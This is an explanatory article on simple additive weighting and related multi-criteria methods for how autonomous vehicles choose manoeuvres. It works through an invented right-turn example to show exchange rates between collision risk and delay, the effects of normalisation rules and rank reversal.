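# Simple additive weighting and other multi-criteria methods for choosing the actions of autonomous systems

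## Choosing an action by several criteria

Multi-criteria decision-making concerns choices among options that differ in several respects, where the option that is best in one respect is often poor in another. Autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars and drones, select their own actions without a person approving each one, and they face such choices continually. A car that brakes early lowers the chance of a collision but arrives later. A drone that flies around a crowd instead of over it uses more of its battery.

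Simple additive weighting (SAW), also called the weighted sum model, is the most basic method of calculating which option to choose. It scores each option from 0 to 1 on each criterion, multiplies each score by the criterion's weight, adds up the products and selects the option with the highest total. Programmers can implement it in a few lines, and an investigator can later trace which number decided the result. How well the total guides action depends on the scales, the weights and whether it makes sense to add the criteria together at all.

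### The action-selection loop

An autonomous system chooses actions in a repeating cycle. It takes in sensor data, models its surroundings, predicts how they will change, lists the actions open to it, compares them, carries one out and starts again with fresh data. The University of York's *Foundational research pillars*, an overview of its safety research, condenses this cycle into a "sense-understand-decide-act" model. Self-driving cars usually split the work among separate software modules. The survey *Evaluating Scenario-based Decision-making for Interactive Autonomous Driving Using Rational Criteria* (2025) lists modules for perception, planning and control, the last of which turns a planned trajectory into commands for the steering wheel and pedals. The car has to keep deciding as it drives because human drivers react to what it does.

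These decisions run on different time scales. In *Autonomous Driving is Hard*, Bin Firoz (2025) separates strategic decisions, such as the choice of route, which hold for minutes or hours, from tactical ones, such as whether to overtake or merge, which hold for seconds to minutes. The lowest level consists of operational decisions, such as how hard to press the brake, which take milliseconds to seconds. He regards the tactical layer as the main unsolved difficulty. Comparing actions by several criteria also suits this layer best, since the car has a few distinct manoeuvres to choose from and enough time to score each of them.

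At a junction, an autonomous car has few manoeuvres to choose from, because its lane and its position within that lane rule most of them out. *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore models the decision as a mapping from the current traffic situation and the driver's attributes to a small set of feasible manoeuvres. The method then rates each manoeuvre on safety, efficiency and how well it matches the planned route.

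The comparison can only be as good as the steps before it. A car may mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, as Bin Firoz points out, or place someone who is standing in the road on the pavement. Poor light or a faulty sensor can cause either error. Scoring methods cannot detect these errors, so even a correct ranking of the manoeuvres will be based on a wrong description of the street.

### A right turn across traffic

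Bin Firoz illustrates the tactical problem with a right turn at a junction, where the car must weigh a longer wait against the risk of turning in front of oncoming vehicles. In an example adapted from his, a self-driving car in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left, approaches a junction where it has to turn right across the path of an oncoming truck. It can accelerate and turn ahead of the truck, maintain its speed and reach the turn just after the truck has passed, or stop at the line and wait until the road is plainly clear.

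Each of these three actions is called an alternative, and each property the car compares them by is called a criterion. The two criteria here are the probability of a collision and the delay in seconds relative to the fastest alternative.

| Alternative | Collision probability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 4 in 10,000 | 0 s |
| Maintain speed | 1 in 10,000 | 3 s |
| Stop | 0.1 in 10,000 | 12 s |

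The figures are invented and greatly overstate the risk of real driving. If each right turn had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, a car making ten a day would have a collision about every three years from right turns alone. Realistic probabilities are so small that they would make the arithmetic hard to follow.

A table of this kind is a decision matrix. *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and System Design* (Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah, 2024) defines it as a table with one row for each alternative, one column for each criterion, and the performance values in the cells. It also distinguishes benefit criteria, where more is better, from cost criteria, where less is better. Collision probability and delay are both cost criteria. If the table recorded the distance covered in the next ten seconds instead of the delay, that column would be a benefit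 criterion, and the designer would have to make sure that improvements in either column moved the score in the same direction.

The choice of columns for the matrix is itself important. In *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey of methods for the RAND Corporation, MacCrimmon (1968) advises dropping criteria (he calls them attributes) that repeat information in other columns. His example is speed, distance and delivery time, any two of which fix the third. He also advises dropping criteria that have the same value for every alternative, since they cannot help to separate them. At the junction, a column for arrival time would repeat the column for delay, and a method that adds up columns would count lost time twice. Passenger comfort would separate the alternatives, because hard acceleration and a full stop are both less pleasant than a steady speed, so leaving it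 out of the table is a simplification.

MacCrimmon also concedes that a table with one value in each cell looks more certain than it is, because the values in most real decisions are uncertain. The collision column accounts for part of this uncertainty by giving a probability. But that probability is itself an estimate, based on the car's measurements of the truck's speed and distance. If the truck is moving faster than measured, the probability of a collision could be much higher than 4 in 10,000.

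### Why dominance rarely settles the choice

Some comparisons need no weights. Suppose the car had a fourth option, to creep forward slowly, with a collision probability of 2 in 10,000 and a delay of 5 seconds. Maintaining speed is safer and quicker, so creeping forward can be ruled out regardless of how safety and time are weighted. An alternative is Pareto-dominated, a term named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

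MacCrimmon notes that testing for dominance requires knowing only which of two values is preferable on each criterion, not the size of the difference or the importance of the criterion. The values can even be "high" and "low" instead of numbers. This makes dominance about the least controversial rule in the field, but also a weak one, because several alternatives usually remain after it is applied.

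MacCrimmon's example shows how few options the dominance test can remove. He compares three imaginary weapon systems, X, Y and Z, on six attributes, including range, delivery time and accuracy. X has the longest range, Y the quickest delivery and Z the best accuracy, so none of them dominates another. He then makes Y as slow as X, which leaves X at least as good as Y on every attribute. The test now eliminates Y, but it cannot choose between X and Z.

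Dominance applies less often as the number of criteria grows. If a coin toss decided which of two alternatives was better on each criterion, one would dominate the other only when all the tosses agreed. For *n* criteria, this happens with probability 1/2 to the power *n* − 1, which is one half for two criteria and 1 in 32 for six. Real criteria are not independent in this way. Where the safer action takes longer, as it often does on the road, dominance is rarer still because the orders by safety and by time tend to be opposite.

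At the junction, accelerating is the quickest and most dangerous option, stopping is the slowest and safest, and maintaining speed is between them on both criteria, so a dominance test eliminates none of the three. The test ignores the sizes of the differences in the table. Maintaining speed instead of accelerating reduces the collision probability by 3 in 10,000 and adds 3 seconds of delay. Stopping instead of maintaining speed reduces it by another 0.9 in 10,000 but adds 9 seconds, so each second of delay reduces the risk by only a tenth as much. Whether stopping is still worthwhile depends on how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, which the table doesn't show.

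Engineers face the same gap when they optimise a design for several objectives. The calculation yields a set of solutions that do not dominate one another, and somebody still has to pick one to build. Wang and colleagues remark that this choice has received little attention in engineering compared with finding the set.

### Safety as an objective and as a requirement

Bin Firoz writes that human drivers may tolerate delay but rarely compromise on safety, and that autonomous vehicles should do the same. He also describes the right turn as a trade-off between waiting and safety. Although a trade-off is a compromise, the two statements are consistent if safety affects the decision in two different ways.

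When safety is treated as an objective, less risk is always better, but a large enough saving in time can outweigh a small increase in risk. A safety requirement instead rules out any alternative that fails to meet it, however much time that alternative would save. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *2.2.1 Defining requirements for SUDA elements* tells engineers to state safety requirements for each element of the sense-understand-decide-act (SUDA) cycle, and to take account of the conditions in which each must hold, such as at night or in heavy rain.

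MacCrimmon describes a rule that the economist Herbert Simon had named satisficing. It uses only requirements, so the decision-maker sets a minimum for every attribute and rejects any option that misses one. Exceeding a minimum doesn't count in an option's favor. In the weapons example, the rule eliminates Y, the fastest of the three systems, because Y fails on yield, accuracy, vulnerability and flexibility. The rule also tends to leave more than one option. At the junction, a maximum collision probability anywhere between 1 and 4 in 10,000 would exclude accelerating but leave the car to choose between maintaining speed and stopping.

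Current driving software often mixes the two. NAVSIM is a benchmark that scores the trajectories such software plans, and *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the formula for its original score:

score = (no at-fault collision) × (stays in drivable area) × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

The terms in the last bracket are objectives, with weights of 5, 2 and 5. A plan with full marks for time to collision and comfort but only half marks for progress gets 9.5/12, or about 0.79. With no progress at all, it would still get 0.58. The two factors in front act as requirements. If the plan causes a collision for which the car is at fault, the first factor is 0 and so is the whole score. *Driving on Registers* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a single failure among the multiplied terms reduces the score to zero, while the added terms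 allow compromise, for instance between comfort and progress.

This formula treats safety as both a requirement and an objective. A collision breaks a requirement, but time to collision, which measures how near the car comes to one, is an objective, so enough progress can offset a shorter time. The requirements are also less rigid than the multiplication suggests. The extended version of the score waives the penalty when the human driver in the same scene broke the same rule. The 2026 work on language models and junctions gives manoeuvres that do not fit the route a substantial penalty, which discourages but does not forbid them. Designers who need a strict requirement therefore have to check that the formula enforces it.

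### Where additive scoring comes from

The idea of offsetting advantages against disadvantages is much older than computers. According to Steuer and Zionts in *Short MCDM History*, Benjamin Franklin allegedly settled important questions by listing the arguments for and against on a sheet of paper, then crossing out arguments of equal importance on opposite sides until only one side had any left. This method compares the total importance of the two sides, as simple additive weighting does, but without assigning numbers.

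Numerical methods for weighing several criteria came into use with operations research, the mathematical study of how organisations make decisions, which grew quickly after the Second World War. Churchman and Ackoff (1954), in *An Approximate Measure of Value*, defined the best course of action as the one with the largest expected total of weighted efficiencies, and proposed estimating the weights from choices that decision-makers made or said they would make.

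Accounts of SAW often cite Fishburn's *Additive Utilities with Incomplete Product Sets* (1967) as its origin, but that paper presents a theorem rather than a scoring method. Fishburn asked when a person's preferences can be represented by giving each criterion its own utilities and adding them up. He showed that, for finite sets, this is possible if the preferences satisfy an additivity axiom, even when some combinations of performance do not exist. At the junction, for example, three levels of risk and three levels of delay make nine combinations, but only three are available to the car; it cannot turn with no delay and a risk of 0.1 in 10,000. The theorem does not show that anyone's preferences satisfy the axiom. Fishburn's *Additive utilities with finite sets* (1967) sets out potential uses in management.

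MacCrimmon's survey a year later reads much more like a manual. He gives the six attributes of his weapon systems weights that sum to 1, rates their performance on a common ten-point scale, and gets totals of 6.7 for Z, 6.5 for X and 4.6 for Y. He reports that people had used additive weighting to choose jobs, computers, investments, military hardware and even disarmament strategies. But he warned that the method needs meaningful weights, comparable numbers and attributes that one can value independently, and that users seldom checked these conditions. He also urged decision-makers to re-examine what their weights implied, for example whether an exceptional delivery time made up for below-average accuracy. A ministry buying missiles has months to do this, but a car's designers have to do it in advance, for junctions they have never seen, because there is no time for it when the car is approaching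 a truck.

Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, presented techniques for assessing attributes that depend on one another, with examples from transport planning and medical treatment. In 1976 he and Ralph Keeney published the book that Steuer and Zionts credit with establishing the theory as a discipline. The simple weighted sum stayed in use alongside the theory. Wang and Rangaiah (2025), in *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making*, a textbook chapter on eight scoring methods, begin with SAW, cite MacCrimmon for it, and list among its limitations that a high score on one criterion can completely make up for a low score on another.

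## How simple additive weighting scores an action

The columns of a decision matrix have different units, so their raw values can't be meaningfully added, as with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 and a delay of 3 seconds. SAW therefore converts every column to a scale from 0 to 1 before adding the values.

### From the matrix to a score

The designer first picks the criteria and numbers them from 1 to *n*. Each criterion *j* gets a utility function, written uⱼ, which turns the raw performance of an action *a* into a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Each criterion also gets a weight, wⱼ. No weight is negative, and together they sum to 1. When the system has to act, it calculates a score for every available action:

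S(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

The system then carries out the action with the highest score. The designer has to add a separate rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the action with the lower collision probability.

Because the weights sum to 1, the score also lies between 0 and 1. Making the weights sum to 1 is a convenience, since only their proportions affect the choice. Doubling every weight, for example, would double every score and leave the order unchanged. Adding the terms separately requires a stronger assumption, that the value of a short delay does not depend on how risky the action is. A later section examines this condition, called preferential independence.

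### The right turn in numbers

For the junction, the designer needs one utility function for collision probability and one for delay. The simplest kind is a straight line between two anchors, the raw values that receive utility 1 and utility 0. Here a collision probability of zero gets utility 1 and a probability of 10 in 10,000 gets utility 0. A delay of 0 seconds gets 1 and a delay of 20 seconds gets 0. If *p* is the collision probability in units of 1 in 10,000 and *d* is the delay in seconds, then:

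safety utility = 1 − p/10

delay utility = 1 − d/20

These anchors stay the same whatever actions the car has open to it. Wang and Rangaiah instead divide by the best value among the available alternatives, or the reverse for cost criteria, a practice with side effects that the next section covers. With a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on delay, the scores are:

| Alternative | Safety utility | Delay utility | Score |
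|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.360 + 0.400 = 0.760 |
| Maintain speed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.540 + 0.340 = 0.880 |
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.594 + 0.160 = 0.754 |

The car maintains its speed, which is close to the best action on both criteria but the best on neither. Accelerating and stopping have almost equal scores because each does well on the criterion where the other does badly. If the wait at the line were 11 seconds instead of 12, stopping would score 0.774 and rank second.

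### The exchange rate between risk and time

Multiplying out the two utility functions gives a shorter formula for the same score:

S = 1 − 0.06p − 0.02d

Each additional 1 in 10,000 of collision probability lowers the score by 0.06, and each additional second lowers it by 0.02. The car will therefore accept an additional 1 in 10,000 of collision probability if that saves more than 3 seconds. This exchange rate depends on the anchors as well as the weights, because each weight is divided by the range between its criterion's anchors: (0.6 / 10) / (0.4 / 20) = 3.

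The exchange rate converts risk into seconds, so each action's total penalty can be expressed in seconds. The penalty is 12 seconds for accelerating (all of it from risk), 6 for maintaining speed and 12.3 for stopping. The order is the same as before.

It also shows how much the choice depends on the designer's judgement. Given the differences in the decision matrix, maintaining speed is better than accelerating if 1 in 10,000 is worth more than 1 second, and stopping is better than maintaining speed only if it is worth more than 10 seconds. The car therefore maintains its speed if the rate is between 1 and 10 seconds, so two designers who set it at 2 and at 8 seconds would get the same action on this turn.

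If a designer accepts an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of collision to save 3 seconds per turn, then 10,000 turns will save 8 hours and 20 minutes and cause one more collision on average. Few designers would write that down as a policy, but the trade-off is hard to see in weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

### The shape of a utility function

With a straight line, every second of delay changes the score by the same amount. But passengers may hardly notice a delay of 3 seconds and become impatient after 10.

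A concave function can express this. Its slope flattens as performance improves, so a second saved matters less when the delay is already short. For example, 1 − (d/20)² gives a utility of 0.98 at 3 seconds and 0.64 at 12 seconds. Maintaining speed then scores 0.93 and stopping 0.85, while accelerating stays at 0.76, so stopping is now clearly better than accelerating. The exchange rate also now varies with the delay. 1 in 10,000 of risk is worth about 10 seconds near a delay of 3 seconds, but only 2.5 seconds near a delay of 12 seconds.

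A step function assigns a utility of 1 to any performance that meets a threshold and 0 to the rest. Suppose the safety threshold is a collision probability of 2 in 10,000. Accelerating then scores 0.40, maintaining speed 0.94 and stopping 0.76. Stopping no longer gets credit for being safer than maintaining speed. Small errors near the threshold can also change the score sharply. Raising an estimate from 1.9 to 2.1 in 10,000 lowers the score by 0.6, compared with 0.012 under the straight line.

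Driving researchers mix these shapes. *Getting SMARTER for Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Alban, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2025) presents SMARTS 2.0, a simulator for testing driving software, and a set of scores. The score for speeding falls in a straight line until the car exceeds the limit by half, then stays flat. Where the limit is 50 km/h, a car loses a fifth of the marks at 55 km/h and all of them at 75 km/h or above. The score for driving in the wrong direction is a step that depends only on whether the car did it.

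Ranks are a tempting substitute for a utility function, but a risky one, because they don't show how much the options differ. *A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (Lowe and Guvenç, 2021) reproduces a table by Peng and colleagues that grades ten ways of swerving around an obstacle from 10 (most comfortable) to 1, according to the greatest sideways acceleration. Going from grade 7 to grade 6 adds 1.15 m/s² of acceleration, while going from 6 to 5 adds only 0.05. This doesn't affect Peng and colleagues' results, because they discard the unsafe manoeuvres first and then compare the rest on comfort alone, where only the order matters. If they added the grades to a score for delay, the difference of 0.05 m/s², which no passenger could feel, would count as much as the difference of 1.15 m/s², which every passenger would feel.

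### Uncertain outcomes

The 12-second delay for stopping is a prediction, and the real wait depends on the traffic. If the road clears after 4 seconds half of the time and after 20 seconds the other half, the average is still 12 seconds. A program could calculate the utility of that average wait, or it could average the utilities of the two possible waits.

Both methods give 0.4 with the straight line, but with the concave function the utility of 12 seconds is 0.64, while the average of the utilities of 4 and 20 seconds is only 0.48. By Jensen's inequality, the average utility under a concave function can never exceed the utility of the average. Using the average utility lowers the score for stopping from 0.85 to 0.79.

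Averaging the utilities is usually the better method, because the passenger will wait either 4 seconds or 20, never the average of 12. But the utilities must then describe people's attitudes to uncertain outcomes. A designer who built the curve by asking people about guaranteed delays has learned how much worse they find 20 seconds than 4, but not necessarily how they feel about an even chance of either.

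Collision probability is a special case because it is already an average over the possible outcomes. If arriving safely has utility 1 and a collision has utility 0, the average utility is 1 minus the probability of a collision, so it falls linearly as that probability rises. The linear safety function in the junction example is a rescaled version of the same line. A designer who replaces it with a curve or a step is no longer averaging over what might happen, but assigning value to the probability itself.

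Even a straight-line utility can give a misleading score if it is cut off at 0 for risks beyond its anchor. Suppose that the risk of 4 in 10,000 for accelerating is the average of two cases. Nine times out of ten, the car has measured the truck's speed correctly and the risk is 2 in 10,000. Otherwise, the truck is faster than it seems and the risk is 22 in 10,000. The utility of the average risk is 0.6. If a program instead converts each case separately and applies the cut-off, the utilities are 0.8 and 0, and their weighted average is 0.72. The score for accelerating then rises from 0.76 to 0.83 although the danger is the same, because the cut-off treats a risk of 22 in 10,000 as if it were 10 in 10,000. Averaging the probabilities first avoids the error, as does letting the utility go below 0.

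### An early application to city driving

Furda and Vlacic (2011), in *Enabling Safe Autonomous Driving in Real-World City Traffic*, applied multi-criteria decision-making to the choice of driving manoeuvres. Their vehicle first worked out which manoeuvres were feasible, then selected the most appropriate one. Lowe and Guvenç describe the first stage as a safety check, which passes only manoeuvres that avoid the obstacle, obey traffic law and suit the surroundings, including other vehicles, kerbs and the weather. If the check works, the weighted sum is calculated only for safe manoeuvres, so a high score for speed cannot make up for danger.

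The second stage used SAW. The designers broke general objectives, such as avoiding an obstacle, into attributes, which are criteria specific enough to rate. Utility functions rated each alternative on each attribute, and weights reflected each attribute's importance. According to a 2015 survey that Lowe and Guvenç reproduce, the criteria covered traffic rules, road boundaries, safety distance, collisions and waiting time. Safety distance and collisions may therefore have affected the sum as well as the check. According to the survey, the method dealt with stretches of road between junctions, so it did not have to handle turns across traffic.

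Lowe and Guvenç reprint an example of the decision matrix, with six alternatives (A1 to A6) and eleven numbered attributes. The table below has a row for each attribute and a column for each alternative, the reverse of the usual layout:

| Attribute | Weight | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | A5 | A6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
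| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted total | 17 | 11 | 12.25 | 12 | 13.25 | 4.5 | 8 |

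The weights sum to 17, so dividing the totals by 17 puts them on the usual scale. A4 ranks first with 0.78 and A2 second with 0.72. A4 leads A2 largely because of attribute 8, which has the highest weight. If that attribute had a weight of 1 instead of 3, the two would tie.

The matrix also illustrates the previous section's advice on choosing criteria. Attribute 4 has the same value for all six alternatives, so it cannot affect their order. Attributes 7 and 11 have the same utilities as each other for every alternative, so in this situation they act as one attribute with a weight of 3. They may well differ in other traffic, which would justify keeping both. A dominance check would have removed only A5, which is no better than A6 on any attribute. Every utility is a multiple of a quarter, which suggests that the designers sorted performance into a few grades.

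Furda and Vlacic tested their decision software in a 3D simulation and then on real vehicles, in experiments that included wireless communication between the vehicles. They concluded in 2011 that the tests showed the approach to be suitable for driving. They had made a similar claim about complex urban traffic in *Real-Time Decision Making for Autonomous City Vehicles* (2010). A vehicle that completes its manoeuvres shows only that the method can run in real time and make workable choices. To show that the weights were right, or that SAW chose better than a simple list of rules, the researchers would have needed to run the alternatives through the same traffic and compare the results.

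### Weighted sums in recent driving research

Weighted sums are still common in driving research, but many researchers now use them to compare trajectories instead of a few named manoeuvres. A trajectory specifies the car's position and speed from moment to moment. In *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Naidja, Font and colleagues (2025) search for the trajectory with the lowest weighted sum of travel time and a safety cost. A lower sum is better here because they add costs instead of utilities.

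The safety cost is calculated from an ellipse around each vehicle, which gets longer as the vehicle speeds up, at the moment when the two ellipses come closest or overlap most. The cost is close to zero when they are far apart, reaches a set value M when they touch and grows exponentially as they overlap. Limits on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, protect the passengers' comfort.

To make the problem easier to solve, Naidja and colleagues then convert the limits on jerk into penalties and add all the terms without weights. The sum still implies an exchange rate between safety and time. Because travel time is measured in seconds, two ellipses that touch add as much to the total as M seconds of driving. With no weights to inspect, readers have to look at the curve to see how this planner trades safety for time.

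They tried the planner at a junction without traffic lights in Versailles. Their test car stopped for about 3.65 seconds to let a human-driven car pass. Without the optimisation, the predicted ellipses would have overlapped. They also compared a planned left turn with 11 turns recorded by a single driver and found less jerk in the planned one, but they caution that the sample is not meant for statistical inference. Minimising a sum can therefore lead a car to give way without an explicit rule to do so, though one encounter is not enough to establish how reliably that happens.

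Alban and colleagues use a weighted average to rank whole driving programs rather than single actions. They give rule compliance a weight of 0.45, time efficiency 0.3, humanness (smooth driving near the centre of the lane) 0.15 and progress towards the goal 0.1, values they say they set empirically. In their junction tests, the program AID came first with 0.598 and VCR second with 0.589. Moving 0.1 of the weight from humanness to rule compliance would put VCR ahead of AID. Drive came third, 0.002 ahead of TF, with by far the highest humanness of the four programs but the worst rule compliance and the least progress.

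The NAVSIM score from the previous section also contains a weighted sum. Some systems built around language models still use scoring. In *Large Language Model based Interactive Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, the language model selects a manoeuvre, then the system generates many slightly different trajectories for it and evaluates them to find the best.

### Simple to check, laborious to set up

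SAW is appealing partly because it takes very little computation. The matrix from Furda and Vlacic requires 66 multiplications, a negligible load even for a cheap processor. Predicting the outcome of each manoeuvre takes far more computation, but any method that compares predicted outcomes has to do this. Lowe and Guvenç add that designers can calculate such matrices in advance for different surroundings and store the results, which helps in an emergency, when the car has very little time.

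The bigger advantage is that people can check the result. Wang and Rangaiah list transparency among the strengths of SAW because users can see how much each criterion and weight contributes to the total. At the junction, maintaining speed scores 0.12 higher than accelerating because it gains 0.18 on safety and loses 0.06 on delay. An investigator who has the car's logged estimates can repeat this calculation by hand. She can also calculate that the car would have accelerated if it had estimated the collision probability of doing so at less than 2 in 10,000. From that threshold, she can work out how large an error in the truck's measured speed would have changed the decision. Software that goes straight from camera images to steering commands doesn't provide a comparable breakdown.

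This clarity requires somebody to write everything down beforehand. The survey in Lowe and Guvenç's review lists two drawbacks of Furda and Vlacic's method, which are that it needs precise information and that people have to specify every weight by hand. Lowe and Guvenç themselves think the main drawback is that people have to define the features, divide them into levels, and write many rules to cover the situations a car might meet. The weights may also have to change with the conditions, since a wide, dry road calls for different priorities from a narrow, icy one. Five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations. A feature that nobody listed has, in effect, a weight of zero. For example, if the matrix has no column for how much of the road the truck hides from view, the scores will be the same whether or not a motorcycle could be behind it, unless the collision estimate already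 allows for that.

Lowe and Guvenç expect the burden to be lighter for emergency manoeuvres, which involve fewer variables than general driving. They also suggest that neural networks or reinforcement learning could estimate the situations and features that people now define by hand. This would save the designers work, but an investigator could then trace the decision only as far back as the utilities, and would have to trust that the network had estimated those correctly.

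## Putting measurements on a zero-to-one scale

The junction example uses anchors that the designer chose in advance: 0 and 10 in 10,000 for collision probability, and 0 and 20 seconds for delay. Many programs instead calculate the scale from the alternatives in the decision matrix, usually by comparing each value with the best or worst in its column. Normalisation is any rule that turns raw measurements into utilities. A rule that takes its scale from the matrix requires no knowledge of roads or trucks, but it lets one alternative change the scores of the others.

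### Four normalisation rules

In the table below, f is the raw value of an alternative on one criterion. The maximum, minimum and sum cover all alternatives available at that moment, while "best" and "worst" are anchors fixed in advance.

| Rule | Benefit criterion | Cost criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Division by the maximum | f / maximum | minimum / f |
| Min-max | (f − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) | (maximum − f) / (maximum − minimum) |
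| Vector | f / √(sum of f²) | 1 − f / √(sum of f²) |
| Fixed anchors | (f − worst) / (best − worst) | (f − worst) / (best − worst) |

Sources differ on how the vector rule handles cost criteria. *Multi-Criteria Decision Making in Chemical and Process Engineering* (2024) gives the inverted formula shown here, but Wang and colleagues use the benefit formula for both kinds of criterion, which suits methods that distinguish benefits from costs at a later step. Used directly in SAW, their version would give actions higher scores for greater danger and delay. Accelerating would score 0.58, stopping 0.40 and maintaining speed 0.24, the reverse of the order that the inverted formula gives.

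Dividing by the maximum preserves ratios on benefit criteria. If one route leaves a drone with 20% of its battery and another leaves it with 40%, the first gets half the utility of the second. Ratios make sense only if zero on the scale means none of the quantity. Temperatures of 20 and 40 °C have a ratio of 0.5, but in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 104, with a ratio of 0.65. The vector rule has the same weakness. Min-max gives the same utilities in Celsius and Fahrenheit because it preserves only the relative sizes of the differences between alternatives.

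For cost criteria, the formula divides the minimum by each value instead of dividing each value by the maximum, which makes the scale nonlinear. In an example from Wang and Rangaiah, four alternatives have values of 2.98, 3.16, 6.33 and 8.25 on a cost criterion, giving utilities of 1, 0.94, 0.47 and 0.36. Each additional unit of cost lowers the utility by about 0.32 between the two best values, but by only 0.06 between the two worst. The formula therefore makes a unit of cost matter over five times as much near the best value as near the worst, whether or not anyone holds that preference.

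### Zeros, ties and short lists

Wang and colleagues warn that division by the maximum fails when the highest value of a benefit criterion is zero or when any value of a cost criterion is zero. This happens in the junction example because accelerating has a delay of 0 seconds. Its delay utility is 0/0, which is undefined, and the other two actions get 0. If the programmer sets 0/0 to 1, stopping scores 0.60, accelerating 0.415 and maintaining speed 0.06. Maintaining speed, the compromise between the other two actions, scores by far the lowest because its delay of 3 seconds gets the same utility as stopping's delay of 12.

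Measuring the total time to clear the junction would avoid the zero. If accelerating takes 4 seconds, the three times are 4, 7 and 16 seconds, and maintaining speed scores 0.29 instead of 0.06, although the traffic is the same and only the starting point of the timing has changed.

Min-max can handle zeros, but if every alternative has the same value on a criterion, the maximum equals the minimum and the formula again gives 0/0. This happens often on the road, for instance when all the manoeuvres obey the speed limit. The programmer can give every alternative the same score on that criterion, whatever it is, without affecting the ranking. The choice of score still changes the totals, which matters if another part of the software compares them with a threshold.

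When there is only one alternative, dividing by the maximum usually gives it a utility of 1 on each criterion, so a car whose only option was extremely dangerous could give that option a perfect score. The vector rule gives a single alternative 0 on every cost criterion, however safe and quick the action is. Scores on any of these scales only compare alternatives with each other, so they do not show whether an action is acceptable.

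Min-max also exaggerates small differences. Wang and colleagues consider a criterion on which the values lie within about 5% of one another. Dividing by the maximum gives every alternative a utility close to 1, but min-max stretches the values over the whole range from 0 to 1. If the only delays were 3.0 and 3.1 seconds, that 0.1-second difference would count as much as the 12-second difference between accelerating and stopping.

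The effect is most extreme when there are only two alternatives. Each gets 1 on the criteria where it is better and 0 where it is worse, so its score is the total weight of the criteria on which it is better. In a choice between accelerating and stopping, stopping scores 0.6 and accelerating 0.4, and these scores would be the same even if stopping took ten minutes.

### A dangerous option that makes the car accelerate

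With all three junction actions, min-max seems to work well. Maintaining speed scores 0.76, stopping 0.60 and accelerating 0.40. Now suppose that the planner adds a fourth action, swerving around the truck, with a collision probability of 40 in 10,000 and a delay of 1 second. Accelerating is both safer and quicker than swerving, so swerving is Pareto-dominated. The table shows the min-max scores before and after the planner adds it:

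| Alternative | Safety utility, three options | Score, three options | Safety utility, four options | Score, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Maintain speed | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Stop | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Swerve | – | – | 0.00 | 0.37 |

Adding swerving as an option makes the car accelerate instead of maintaining its speed, even though it never chooses to swerve. The new option widens the range of the safety scale from 3.9 in 10,000 to 39.9 in 10,000. The difference in risk between accelerating and maintaining speed, 3 in 10,000, used to cover 77% of that range and now covers less than 8%. The delay scale still runs from 0 to 12 seconds, so accelerating has the same advantage in delay as before.

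The same change appears in the exchange rate between collision probability and delay. With three options, 1 in 10,000 of collision probability counts as much as 4.6 seconds of delay, and with four it counts as much as 0.45 seconds. The car prefers accelerating whenever the rate is below 1 second, which happens if a fourth option has a collision probability above about 18 in 10,000 and a delay of no more than 12 seconds.

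This is a rank reversal, a change in the order of two alternatives caused by adding or removing a third. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) defines the term more broadly, to include reversals caused by changes of scale or weighting procedure that should make no difference. It traces the systematic study of the problem to Belton and Gear, who found it in the analytic hierarchy process, a method based on pairwise comparisons. It also notes that researchers have reported similar effects in SAW.

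Removing an option can also reverse the order. Suppose that a safety check excludes accelerating and leaves only maintaining speed and stopping. The safety scale shrinks to 0.9 in 10,000, the delay scale shrinks to 9 seconds, and the car stops. The same weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have now produced three different choices:

| Available actions | Worth of 1 in 10,000 under min-max | Choice under min-max | Choice under fixed anchors |
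|---|---|---|---|
| Maintain speed, stop | 15 s | Stop | Maintain speed |
| Accelerate, maintain speed, stop | 4.6 s | Maintain speed | Maintain speed |
| Accelerate, maintain speed, stop, swerve | 0.45 s | Accelerate | Maintain speed |

A program could discard dominated alternatives before normalising, which would remove swerving in this example. But if swerving were one second quicker than accelerating, neither would dominate the other. Accelerating would then score 0.91 and maintaining speed 0.86, so the car would still accelerate.

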